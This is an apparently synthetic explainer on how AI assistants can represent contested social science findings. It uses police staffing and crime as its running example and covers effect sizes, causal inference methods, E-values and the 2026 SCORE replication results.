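# How AI assistants should represent contested findings in social science

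## What makes a social science finding contested?

An empirical finding in social science is contested when informed people dispute what causes it, how large it is, how widely it applies or what it means for policy. People ask AI assistants whether guns cause deaths, whether a higher minimum wage lowers employment, whether children do worse with one parent, and whether having more police reduces crime. Social scientists have studied all of these questions for decades, and many of their findings are contested.

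People seldom dispute every part of a finding. The question "Does having more police reduce crime?" involves four levels of a claim: the measured pattern (do police numbers and crime go together in the records?), its cause (does one cause the other?), the effect's size and reach (how large is it, and in which places does it hold?), and what should be done (should a city hire more officers?). An assistant can have good grounds for confidence at one level and very poor grounds at the next.

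### The four levels, with police as the example

Across 59 large US cities from 1970 to 1992, police and crime were positively correlated, meaning that cities with more police tended to have more crime (Levitt 1997, *Using Electoral Cycles in Police Hiring*). This may surprise people who expect police to reduce crime. Levitt, an economist, pointed out that Detroit had twice as many officers per resident as Omaha and more than four times the rate of violent crime. People can also dispute the pattern itself, since victims report fewer than half of all crimes and police records are therefore an imperfect count, but better counting can settle that kind of dispute.

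None of this means that officers made Detroit violent. A city with a lot of crime has reason to hire a lot of police, so the crime may explain the size of the force. A confounder, a third factor that influences both, could also produce the correlation. Measuring the effect of police would require comparing Detroit with an otherwise identical city that employed more officers. No such city exists, so researchers have to approximate the comparison. *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) studied 242 US cities in two ways. One analysis used the timing of federal grants for hiring officers, which changed police numbers for reasons that had little to do with that year's crime. The other corrected for errors in the official headcounts, which can hide a real effect. Both indicated that larger forces reduce homicide. The paper also reports "a strong consensus in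 the academic literature" that police numbers and visible presence reduce crime. Some of the work behind that consensus is by the same researchers, but *Understanding Trends in Law Enforcement Staffing* (Martin, Premkumar and colleagues, 2026), a nonpartisan brief on California, interprets the research the same way.

Researchers agree less about how large the effect is and how widely it applies. Chalfin and colleagues estimate that each additional officer prevents between 0.06 and 0.1 homicides a year, or one for every 10 to 17 officers. The University of Cincinnati's *To Hire or Not to Hire* (2016) describes a review of 229 findings from more than 60 studies, whose reviewers judged the overall effect of force size tiny and much smaller than the effect of changing how police work. The older studies in that review may explain part of the gap. Levitt cites a survey of 22 comparisons between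 cities, 18 of which found either no relationship or more crime where there were more police, as one would expect if high-crime cities hire more officers. The cities in Chalfin and colleagues' sample averaged about 400 officers per 100,000 residents, against roughly 250 nationally, and it is unclear whether their estimate holds in small towns or outside the United States.

Suppose two people accept every number in that paper. Each extra officer also makes between 7 and 22 more arrests a year for low-level offences such as drug possession and liquor violations. This works out to roughly 120 to 220 such arrests for each homicide prevented. One person thinks a life saved is worth it, while the other thinks arrests on this scale, which fall disproportionately on Black residents, are a harm the city should not inflict. They could agree about every effect of hiring police and still disagree about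 whether to hire more.

Some facts would still help them, such as how much violence the city could prevent by spending the same money on street lighting or summer jobs. Chalfin and colleagues call it "an open question" whether communities should move money from policing to such alternatives. But facts alone cannot settle what to do, and this is the only one of the four levels where values are a necessary part of the answer. At the other levels, people's values may influence what they look for and how hard they check an unwelcome result, but they don't change the correct answer to a question such as how many homicides an officer prevents.

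Informed people can accept the same pattern but differ on its cause and on how to respond. US homicides fell by about 18% in 2025, the largest one-year drop on record, to a rate of about 4.2 per 100,000 people. The experts interviewed in The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why Are Homicides Declining Across the United States?* (2026) accept that pattern but emphasise different causes. John Roman of the University of Chicago points to the return of local government jobs lost in the pandemic. Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute points to police who concentrated on the most violent people and places. Shani Buggs of the University of California, Davis, points to federal money that let cities act through many agencies at once. These explanations are compatible, and all the experts said that they could not yet tell which approaches were working where. Even so, Lehman would spend more federal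 money on hiring and keeping police officers, and Buggs would restore the funding for community-based programmes.

### What the statistical terms mean

An assistant that explains research on police will soon use a handful of technical terms, and several of them have everyday meanings that mislead.

Effect size is how large a difference or relationship is, not how sure anyone is that it exists. The claim that police reduce homicide includes an effect size only if it says by how much, such as one fewer homicide for every 10 to 17 officers.

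Statistical significance concerns how easily chance could have produced a result. To calculate a p-value, researchers suppose that there is no real difference and work out how often data at least as lopsided as theirs would then turn up. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. People often misread p-values, and the American Statistical Association tried to correct them in *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016). One of its principles, as listed in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016), is that a p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true.

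Statistical significance does not measure importance. In one of Chalfin and colleagues' two analyses, the increase in low-level arrests was 70% greater per head for Black residents than for White residents, but with a p-value of 0.1, the difference is not significant by the usual convention. An assistant would be wrong to report this as "there was no racial difference", because the estimated gap is large, though the data are too noisy to rule out chance. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a significant difference as an important one, because in a big enough dataset a trivial difference can be highly significant.

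A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. *Progress toward national estimates of police use of force* estimates that US state and local agencies used force in 337,594 incidents in 2012, with a 95% confidence interval from 327,124 to 348,064. The estimate is based on a sample of agencies, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different total. If researchers repeatedly drew samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true figure. The interval accounts only for this sampling variation, so if agencies under-report force, the true number could lie well outside it. Some ranges are not confidence intervals. The range of 0.06 to 0.1 homicides per officer, for example, gives two estimates from two methods, each with its own interval.

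In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lottery who receives a treatment. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, so a later gap between them is due either to the treatment or to luck, and a significance test is used to judge how plausible luck is. Nobody assigns police forces to cities by lottery, which is why so much of this research depends on grants and other accidents of timing. Experiments inside one city are easier to arrange. Levitt mentions a Kansas City study from the early 1970s that varied the number of police on 15 patrol beats and found no statistically significant difference in crime (he calls it quasi-experimental, so it falls short of a full trial). With only 15 beats, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and moving patrols around a city differs from enlarging its force.

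### Calibration and even-handedness

The remaining two terms describe the answer an assistant gives, not the research behind it.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out true. If an assistant calls a hundred different claims "75% likely", about 75 of them should be true. Words like "probably" and "research shows" also express confidence, though less exactly. In published guidance, Anthropic asks its assistant Claude to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". Such honesty is necessary for calibration but not sufficient, because the assistant's confidence may itself be misplaced. Anthropic therefore also asks that Claude's uncertainty rest on evidence and sound reasoning.

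*Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models report the positions of political parties. It distinguishes two failures, false certainty (claiming more than the evidence supports) and false uncertainty (claiming less).

Even-handedness means applying the same standards of evidence, engagement and wording to opposing political sides, even if one side comes out of an answer better. Chalfin and colleagues' paper on policing is a convenient test. The fall in homicides suits people who want larger forces, who are more often on the right, and the rise in low-level arrests suits people who want smaller ones, who are more often on the left. Both results come from the same group of cities and the same two methods. If an assistant introduced the first result with "some studies suggest" and the second with "research shows", it would need a reason for the difference,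 such as a wider margin of error for the homicide result. If its only reason was that one conclusion was more welcome, it would be using two standards, whichever result got the stronger wording.

An assistant can look well calibrated on average while being overconfident about findings that suit one side and underconfident about findings that suit the other, because the two errors can cancel in the total. Peters and colleagues make a similar point about parties, noting that a model with a high overall score can still serve some of them worse than others. Developers also describe the goal differently. According to the primer *LLM Civic Discourse*, Anthropic speaks of even-handedness and OpenAI mainly of objectivity.

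### Two bad answers

Suppose an assistant answers the police question by saying that cities with more officers have more violent crime, so hiring police doesn't work and the money should go elsewhere. The first claim is true of the cities Levitt studied. But the answer assumes that the officers had no effect on crime, when high crime may have led those cities to hire more officers. It then recommends a policy without considering how large the effect of police is or what people value.

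That version would please some people on the left. Someone on the right could just as easily argue that police pulled back in 2020 and homicides jumped by 29%, so cities should hire more officers. This argument fails at the same level, because unemployment, school closures and a surge in gun sales came in the same year, and Pew lists all of them as possible contributors. Other research provides good evidence that police reduce homicide, but this argument does not.

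The other bad answer is that experts disagree about whether police reduce crime, and that it depends on many factors. Experts do disagree about how large the effect is and what cities should do, but the person asked whether police reduce crime, and most of the recent research on that causal question indicates that they do. The answer therefore conveys false uncertainty. If it also presented "they do" and "they don't" as equally supported, it would be an example of false balance. Anthropic's guidance calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice". A reader who has heard only that experts disagree can't tell whether the dispute is over how many homicides an officer prevents (0.06 or 0.1) or over whether officers prevent any.

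Newspaper columnists often make both mistakes. But columnists are named and usually have a known leaning, so a reader who dislikes it can find one who errs the other way. An assistant with a slant may repeat it to everyone who asks, and most of them will never see the answers other people got. Anthropic's guidance gives this as a reason for restraint, since nudging so many people towards one view "could have an outsized effect on society". ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). If one in a hundred of them asked about police and crime once, ChatGPT would give 12 million answers.

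Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 250,000 conversations, about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. On Election Day, about 10% touched on politics, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). In the earlier sample, people asked to be told whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations. They wanted information far more often, so a slant in an assistant would mostly reach them through answers to factual questions like the one about police.

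## When does a strong correlation show a cause?

A correlation shows a cause only once the other explanations for it have been ruled out. The statistician Ronald Fisher explained in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958) that if A and B are correlated, A may cause B, B may cause A (reverse causation), or a confounder may cause both. Crime and police numbers in Detroit are an example of reverse causation. Fisher's own example was a correlation between Britain's apple imports and its divorces, which tended to be high in the same years. The correlation was large and statistically significant, but nobody thought the imports were causing the divorces.

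Selection is a broader problem. People usually end up in one group or another for a reason, so the groups would often have differed even without the factor being studied. Selection also affects who appears in the data. A survey of teenagers in school, for example, misses those who have been expelled.

### An after-school club that does nothing

Suppose a city runs an after-school club that has no effect on crime. The police arrest 5% of the city's richer children and 20% of its poorer ones, whether or not they attend. Richer children make up 80% of the club's members and 20% of the children who don't belong.

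Out of every 100 members, the police arrest 4 of the 80 richer children and 4 of the 20 poorer ones, or 8% in total. Out of every 100 non-members, they arrest 1 of the 20 richer children and 16 of the 80 poorer ones, or 17%. The risk ratio, one group's risk divided by the other's, is 17/8, or 2.125. A newspaper could truthfully report that children outside the club are more than twice as likely to have an arrest record, and many readers would conclude that the club works.

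The mistake is easier to see with an identity that holds for any comparison of two groups:

observed difference = causal effect + selection bias

The causal effect here is the members' arrest rate minus the rate they would have had without the club. Selection bias is that hypothetical rate minus the non-members' rate. When we add the two, the hypothetical rate cancels out, which leaves the observed difference (the textbook chapter *Selection Problem* gives the same derivation in symbols). In this city the observed difference is 8% minus 17%, or −9 percentage points. The causal effect is zero, so selection bias accounts for all nine points.

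In real life, nobody knows what the members' arrest rate would have been without the club, because they joined it. A researcher who has only the two arrest rates can't tell whether the club prevented nine arrests per hundred children or none.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Suppose that the researcher has no records of family income. She can still ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the whole gap, and VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed a simple way to answer. They describe a confounder by two ratios: how much it raises the risk of the outcome, and how much more common it is in one group than in the other. The most that it can inflate a risk ratio is the product of these two numbers divided by their sum minus one. If we set the two numbers equal and ask how large they must be to produce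 the observed risk ratio (RR), we get what VanderWeele and Ding call the E-value:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the club this is 2.125 + √(2.125 × 1.125), or about 3.67. A hidden factor could explain the whole gap if it made arrest 3.67 times as likely and was 3.67 times as common among non-members, but not if both figures were lower. A factor that only tripled the risk of arrest would have to be about 4.9 times as common among non-members to explain it.

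Whether an E-value is high depends on which confounders are plausible in the case at hand. An E-value of 3.67 might seem high because, as VanderWeele and Ding remark, twofold or threefold effects are not particularly common in the biomedical and social sciences. But poverty in this city quadruples the risk of arrest and is four times as common among non-members. By VanderWeele and Ding's formula, poverty could inflate a risk ratio by a factor of up to 16/7, or about 2.29, which is more than enough to explain away the association.

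E-values and p-values answer different questions, and VanderWeele and Ding illustrate this with two findings on breastfeeding. Breastfed children had a 20% lower risk of leukaemia, with a p-value below 0.001 but an E-value of only 1.8. Among premenopausal women, those who had breastfed for 6 to 12 months had half the odds of ovarian cancer, with a p-value of 0.006 and an E-value of 3.4. Chance is a less likely explanation for the leukaemia result, but a confounder could explain it more easily. (The cancer study had not adjusted for social class, which is a reason to discount its higher E-value.)

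Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, object that the E-value is only the risk ratio in another form and contains no information about actual confounders. They tested it on the records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients, some of whom had taken a common type of painkiller and some of whom later received a psychiatric diagnosis. They treated 14 recorded traits, such as age and type of cancer, as the complete list of confounders. Adjusting for all 14 gave a risk ratio of 1.15, which they treated as the true value. Adjusting for none gave a similar ratio of 1.24, with an E-value of 1.79. Yet the two ratios that describe the omitted traits were about 9.9 and 261, far above the E-value. Omitting the traits caused little bias because these two ratios compare the most extreme combinations of traits, which very few patients have.

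A high E-value can therefore be falsely reassuring, since many modest confounders may together exceed it. A low E-value can also cause needless alarm, because confounders that exceed it may barely affect the result. Sjölander and Greenland also cite a review of 516 published E-values, in which the median was 1.82 where researchers thought confounding unlikely to affect their results and 1.88 where they thought it likely. The researchers were therefore making little use of the E-value when they judged confounding.

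In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, a reply to earlier critics, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) accept that the E-value works best when researchers are worried about a single unmeasured confounder. Sjölander and Greenland agree but think such cases are rare. The E-value is therefore useful for checking whether one specific confounder, such as family income, could produce the correlation by itself, but it is a poor way to judge a study overall.

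### Statistical adjustment

If the researcher has income records, she can compare richer members with richer non-members and poorer members with poorer non-members. The arrest rate is 5% in both richer groups and 20% in both poorer groups, so the apparent benefit of the club disappears. Regression, the most common method of adjustment, does much the same for many recorded traits at once.

Adjustment accounts only for confounders that researchers have measured well, so those who rely on it must assume that no important ones are left. Peng Ding warns in the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) that the data cannot validate this assumption. The economist Josh Angrist gives an example in Marginal Revolution University's *Selection Bias*. Graduates of private US universities earn 14% more than graduates of public ones, and adjusting for test scores, family background and a few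 other traits reduces the gap to 9%. But when the economists Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger compared students who had applied to and been accepted by the same sets of universities, the gap almost disappeared. Differences in ambition, and in ability that test scores miss, had probably produced the 9% gap.

Researchers can sometimes test whether statistical adjustment works by comparing its results with those of a randomised trial. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde did this with a US job training programme that had chosen its trainees by lottery. The trial showed that training raised men's yearly earnings by about $886. LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with men from national surveys and adjusted for the differences between them and the trainees, using the standard methods of the time. The estimates varied widely, and many implied that training had sharply reduced earnings. The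 adjustment had to account for a large gap, since the survey men had earned an average of $14,000 to $19,000 in 1975 and the trainees about $3,000.

Later researchers got close to the trial's result by discarding the men in the survey who least resembled the trainees. Imbens and Xu (2024) reanalysed the data in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* and found that adjustment can sometimes reproduce a trial's result. They recommend placebo tests, in which researchers look for an effect where there can't be one. Training that began after 1975 could not have changed earnings in 1975, but the adjusted comparisons generally showed an "effect" on them anyway. Some hidden difference between the groups evidently remained, even where the estimates looked right. An equivalent test for the club would compare arrests before anyone joined.

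Adjusting for the wrong variable can hide a real effect or create a false one, so adjusting for more variables isn't always better. Suppose a club for teenagers reduces arrests by keeping them in school. A researcher who compares only members and non-members with the same school attendance removes that effect from the comparison, and may conclude that the club does nothing.

Adjusting for a shared consequence of the treatment and the outcome is worse. Imagine that the city assigns a mentor to every club member and to every child with an arrest record. Among richer children with mentors, 5% of the members have been in trouble with the police, as before, but every non-member has, because non-members can get a mentor only by being arrested. A researcher who controls for mentoring would wrongly conclude that the club, which has no effect, prevents nearly all crime. She should choose her variables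 by asking what causes what, and generally adjust for those that came before the treatment and influenced both it and the outcome.

### Sibling comparisons

A researcher who can't measure everything about a family can compare siblings, one who joined the club and one who didn't. This controls for whatever the siblings share, including their parents' income and education, much of their upbringing, and things nobody has thought of. Ordinary siblings also share about half of their genetic variation, and identical twins share essentially all of it.

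But something led one child to join and the other to stay at home. If the calmer sibling joined, temperament is still a confounder. *Associations Between General and Specific Psychopathology Factors and 10-Year Clinically Relevant Outcomes*, a study of Swedish twins and siblings, notes that sibling comparisons can even amplify confounding by things siblings don't share, because they use only pairs who differ in the suspected cause.

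Sibling comparisons are also unusually sensitive to errors in the records. Siblings tend to have similar experiences, so much of any recorded difference between them may be error. In *Familial confounding or measurement error?*, Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024) simulated studies of 2,000 sibling pairs in which the exposure affected the outcome and family background confounded nothing. When error made up 30% of the variation in the recorded exposure and siblings' recorded exposures had a correlation of 0.4, about 90% of the simulated studies produced false but statistically significant evidence of family confounding.

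When a correlation shrinks among siblings, the reason may be family background or poor measurement. Better measurements can help to show which. *Maternal body mass index in early pregnancy and autism in offspring* found that the link between a mother's weight and autism in her child weakened among siblings in both Denmark and Sweden. Danish mothers reported their own weight, but clinics weighed the Swedish mothers, so faulty reports are unlikely to explain the Swedish result.

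### Natural experiments

In a natural experiment, an accident or a rule changes who gets the treatment for reasons unrelated to the outcome. For example, Chalfin and colleagues used federal hiring grants, and Levitt used elections because cities tend to hire police officers before them. Economists at Princeton's Industrial Relations Section did much to develop these methods, and Scott Cunningham's *Unconfoundedness* describes these economists as generally sceptical that adjustment alone could remove selection bias.

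For the club, the accident might be a new bus route that makes it easier for children in one neighbourhood to attend. If arrests then fall there but not in similar neighbourhoods, the children's ambition or temperament is a poor explanation, since they didn't choose the route. The researcher must assume that the route affects arrests only through the club. She would be wrong if the bus also took teenagers to jobs. Levitt's method would mislead in the same way if mayors repaired street lights before elections as well as hiring officers.

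The estimate is also less reliable when the bus raises membership only slightly. If membership rises by 5 percentage points, the researcher has to divide any change in the neighbourhood's arrest rate by 0.05 to get the effect on each child who joined. An unrelated fall of half a percentage point in the arrest rate would then look like a ten-point benefit. Even a correct estimate applies only to the children who joined because of the bus, who may differ from those who would have joined anyway.

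### Randomised trials

If a club has more applicants than places, it can draw lots to decide who gets in. As Fisher explained, when a lottery alone decides who gets a treatment, neither the outcome nor any hidden factor can have influenced who got it.

The lottery prevents selection bias only if the researchers compare all the winners with all the losers. Some winners will never attend, and some losers will find another club. If the researchers compare only the winners who attended with the losers, they reintroduce selection bias. The same happens if more troubled families move away and drop out of one group than the other. Many participants in the training programme LaLonde studied never completed their follow-up interviews. A trial can also mislead if the children influence each other. For example, members might keep their non-member friends out of trouble, which would make the club look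 less effective than it is.

Many important questions cannot be studied with a randomized trial. For example, researchers cannot randomly assign children to live with one parent or two, or households to own a gun.

### Does the result hold elsewhere?

A study can correctly estimate an effect for its participants and still not predict the effect for other people, which researchers call the problem of external validity. In the training programme LaLonde studied, earnings rose substantially for women, while men gained less and some groups of men gained almost nothing. Imbens and Xu report an estimated gain of $886 for the men in LaLonde's sample but $1,794 for a widely used subset of them, which had higher unemployment before the programme.

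The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that evidence that a policy worked in one place is not yet evidence that it will work in another. A policy needs supporting conditions, and a trial can succeed without identifying them. One of her examples is class size. A trial in Tennessee in the 1980s found that smaller classes raised test scores. In 1996 California began cutting class sizes statewide, and schools had to find thousands of extra teachers and classrooms at short notice. Many of the new teachers were inexperienced, and the gains were much harder to detect. Nothing was wrong with the Tennessee result, but that trial was small enough to run without creating a shortage of teachers.

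The economist Charles Manski uses the phrase "incredible certitude" for exact policy predictions that depend on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. He prefers to show how the answer changes with the assumptions, which works well for the club. 8% of members have an arrest record. Without the club, that rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%, so the club could have raised it by up to 8 percentage points or lowered it by up to 92. If we assume that members would have done no worse than non-members without the club, the largest possible reduction shrinks to 9 points. If we assume that they would have done exactly as badly as non-members, we get a single figure, a reduction of 9 points. The club's true effect is zero, and only this last answer excludes it.

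### When "correlation is not causation" is a bad objection

These difficulties let people answer any correlation they dislike by saying that it isn't causation. Someone can say this about a correlation between guns and deaths, or about one between single parenthood and trouble at school. If that answer were enough, nobody could learn anything about causes without a randomized trial.

Fisher argued that the correlation between smoking and lung cancer did not prove that smoking causes the disease. He pointed out that no one could order a thousand teenagers to smoke thirty cigarettes a day, and that nineteen studies of the same kind might all share the same flaw. He suggested that the early stages of lung cancer might cause irritation that leads people to smoke, or that an inherited trait might cause both the smoking and the cancer.

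These possibilities were reasonable to raise in the 1950s, but they could be tested, and the evidence went against them. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues examined whether an unknown factor, X, could explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) reports that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers about 60 times. To explain a ninefold difference by itself, X would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could suggest a plausible candidate. VanderWeele and Ding calculate an E-value of 20.9 from a study of 187,783 men, compared with 3.67 for the club.

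*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce, 2016) describes a different problem with the theory that an inherited constitution explained the link between smoking and lung cancer. Lung cancer had become far more common within a few decades, and genes don't spread through a population that fast. Trends over time are usually weak evidence of a cause, but this one was very good evidence against inheritance, the main rival explanation. Heavier smokers also died of lung cancer more often than light smokers, people who quit had a lower risk than those who continued, and tar caused cancer in laboratory animals. A 1996 study of identical twins who differed in their smoking found more lung cancer in the smokers, but the question had been settled long before.

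The smoking case suggests a fair rule for anyone who says that correlation is not causation. They should name the other explanation, say what else would be true if it were right, and check whether it is true. They should also apply this test to findings they like. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* records that British American Tobacco was still saying in 2003 that the role of cigarette smoke in causing disease had not been "scientifically established", which by then was an excuse. Still, few correlations in social science are close to ninefold, and a plausible confounder is often easy to name for a twofold one like the club's.

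### What an assistant may say

How much an assistant can claim depends on which explanations the evidence has excluded. Suppose a user asks about another club, whose effectiveness is unknown, and the best available study found fewer arrests among its members.

| Best evidence | What the assistant may say |
|---|---|
| Raw comparison | "Members are less likely to have an arrest record. Richer children join more often, and that could explain the whole gap." |
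| Statistical adjustment | "Members have fewer arrests than non-members from similar families. Some other difference, such as motivation, could still be the reason." |
| Sibling comparison | "Members have fewer arrests than their own brothers and sisters who stayed away, so family income is an unlikely explanation. The siblings may have differed in other ways." |
| Natural experiment | "Arrests fell where a new bus route made it easier to attend. The club is the likely reason, unless the route changed something else." |
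| Randomised trial | "The club reduced arrests among the children in the trial. It may work less well elsewhere or on a larger scale." |

These sentences assume that each study was done well. A trial that lost half its participants may deserve less confidence than a careful natural experiment, and Vandenbroucke and colleagues warn against ranking evidence by design alone. Evidence is stronger when several designs with different weaknesses give the same answer, because no single flaw is likely to explain them all. An assistant can therefore say without caveat that smoking causes lung cancer, even though nobody has run a trial that assigned people to smoke.

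An assistant should be just as careful about claiming that something doesn't work. If the only evidence for a club is a raw comparison, a sceptical user may want to hear that the club is useless. The assistant should say that nobody has yet found out whether it works, because weak evidence for an effect doesn't show that there is no effect.

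## How far can a published finding be trusted?

A study can rule out every confounder and still be wrong, because its sample was unlucky or because its authors tried several analyses and reported only the one that worked. Researchers check for this by replication, which is testing a claim again with new data. When a large programme called SCORE did this for 164 papers from well-known social science journals, about half replicated. Psychologists began to speak of a "replication crisis" in the 2010s, after many well-known findings failed such tests.

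### How false findings get published

Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, and call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Even if nobody cheats or makes a mistake, about 5% of the 80 false hypotheses, or 4, will pass by luck. How many true ones pass depends on statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect that exists. At 50% power, 10 of the 20 true hypotheses pass, so 4 of the 14 positive results are false. If the researchers use smaller samples and have only 20% power, 4 true and 4 false hypotheses pass, so half of the positive results are false.

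Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave the general formula. If R is the number of true hypotheses for each false one (here 20/80, or 0.25), then at the 5% threshold:

share of positive results that are true = (power × R) / (power × R + 0.05)

Power in real research can be very low. Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered*, collected over 16,000 tests from about 2,000 articles and estimated that the median analysis had about 10% power. At that level, testing the 100 hypotheses would produce 2 true positives and 4 false positives.

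The formula doesn't establish the claim in Ioannidis's title, because the result depends on R, which nobody knows. If 50 of the 100 hypotheses were true, 50% power would give 25 true positives and 2.5 false ones, so 91% of the positive results would be true. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect. But they thought Ioannidis's argument was partly circular, because his model gives studies so little weight that even a meta-analysis, which combines many studies, can provide only modest evidence. The model also treats every hypothesis as simply true or false, as *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* explains. In social science, an effect may well exist but be much smaller than the published figure.

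Low statistical power makes significant findings likely to exaggerate the true effect. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and a correlation of 1 means a perfect one. In a study of 200 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, about three in ten such studies will reach that threshold, and all of them will overstate the correlation by roughly 40% or more.

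Published findings give a skewed picture of research because studies that find no statistically significant effect (null results) often go unpublished. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to classify about 100,000 political science articles. Among those that relied on statistics, fewer than 2% had abstracts that reported only null results, and over 90% highlighted a significant result. They estimate that significant results are 10 to 100 times as likely as null results to be published. Editors are only partly responsible, because researchers often don't write up null results.

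One remedy is the registered report, in which a journal accepts a study on the strength of its plan, before anyone knows the result. Briggs and colleagues cite an early comparison in psychology, where 96% of results were significant in standard articles and 44% in registered reports. (Researchers may also save their riskier ideas for registered reports, which would explain some of the gap.)

Flexible analysis adds more false positives. If a treatment does nothing and a researcher checks it against five unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one will be significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. She may sincerely believe the significant outcome was the right one to look at. Ioannidis extended his formula to cover this. If researchers turn one in ten of their failed tests into a positive result, the 100 hypotheses at 50% power produce 11 true positives and about 12 false ones.

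### The SCORE replications

In 2015 the psychologist Brian Nosek and a large group of colleagues published their attempts to replicate 100 psychology papers. The attempts matched the original results only 39% of the time, according to The New York Times (2026). The project left open whether other social sciences had the same problem.

SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) was a much broader test, funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It involved 865 researchers and drew on 3,900 papers published from 2009 to 2018, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The main results appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

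Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 of these papers. They had their plans reviewed in advance, used the original materials where they could, and generally had larger samples than the original studies (a median of 545 against 206). They counted a replication as successful if it gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 151 claims (55.1%) replicated. Some papers contributed several claims, and the rate is 49.3% if each paper counts once.

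The effects were also smaller in the replications, where the median correlation was 0.10, down from 0.25 in the original studies. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in the other, so for a typical relationship that share fell from about 6% to 1%.

Tyner and colleagues applied 13 different criteria for success, and the replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from combining the original and new evidence, which means the original result was part of the evidence used to judge it. The lowest came from checking whether the original estimate fell inside the replication's confidence interval. A replication that finds a real effect can still fail that test if the effect is smaller or larger than the original estimate. The median rate was 49.3%, so "about half" is a fair summary, but anyone who quotes a replication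 rate should say what counted as success.

Some of the decline was inevitable. The researchers chose only positive results, and results that clear a threshold have usually been helped by chance, so they tend to be smaller when the study is repeated. Teams also picked studies they could afford to repeat, and about a third of the papers were in psychology, where experiments are often cheap.

The median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11 in replications that collected new data, but only from 0.13 to 0.10 in those that used existing data not used in the original study, such as another survey. Most research on police numbers or the minimum wage uses existing records, so those effects may shrink less than the headline figure suggests. About half of the results in each group were significant.

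### Checking the original data

In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, another SCORE team (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeating the same analysis on the same data gives the same numbers. They could get the authors' data for only 24% of 600 papers. They tested 143, and the Center for Open Science reports that 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately (within 15% of the original effect, for example). The approximate rate was 91% when the authors had shared both data and code, and 38% when the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Some of the failures with rebuilt datasets were probably due to mistakes in the rebuilding.

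A result can also depend on reasonable choices that another analyst would have made differently. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland et al., 2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data from each of 100 studies. In 74% of the 504 reanalyses, the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original authors. Another 24% found no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2% found the opposite. Effect sizes matched less often, with 34% of the reanalyses coming within 0.05 standard deviations of the original estimate and 57% within 0.2.

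All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims. The share was nearly half for claims from experiments but less than a third for those from observational studies, in which researchers don't control who gets the treatment. Most of the evidence on guns, wages and family structure is observational. Analysts who rated their own expertise highly reached different results from the original about as often as the others did, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

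Newer papers may be somewhat more reliable. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, checked 110 articles published in 2022 and 2023 in leading journals that require authors to share data and code. More than 85% of the claims reproduced, and 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant, in the same direction, under other reasonable analyses. The median effect was 99% of its original size. Many journals had tightened their rules by then, but Brodeur and colleagues warn that these figures may be an upper bound because the sample is selective. The 72% is also close to SCORE's 74%, although the two projects counted differently. Sharing data makes errors easier to find, but analysts still have to make choices that can affect the results.

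### Are some fields more reliable?

Tyner and colleagues break down their replications by field:

| Field | Papers tested | Replicated | Median correlation, original | Median correlation, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Education | 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
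| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Chance could easily produce differences this large between the replication rates (p = 0.76), and education's high rate comes from only 13 papers. These rates therefore give an assistant no basis for trusting an economist's result more or less than a psychologist's.

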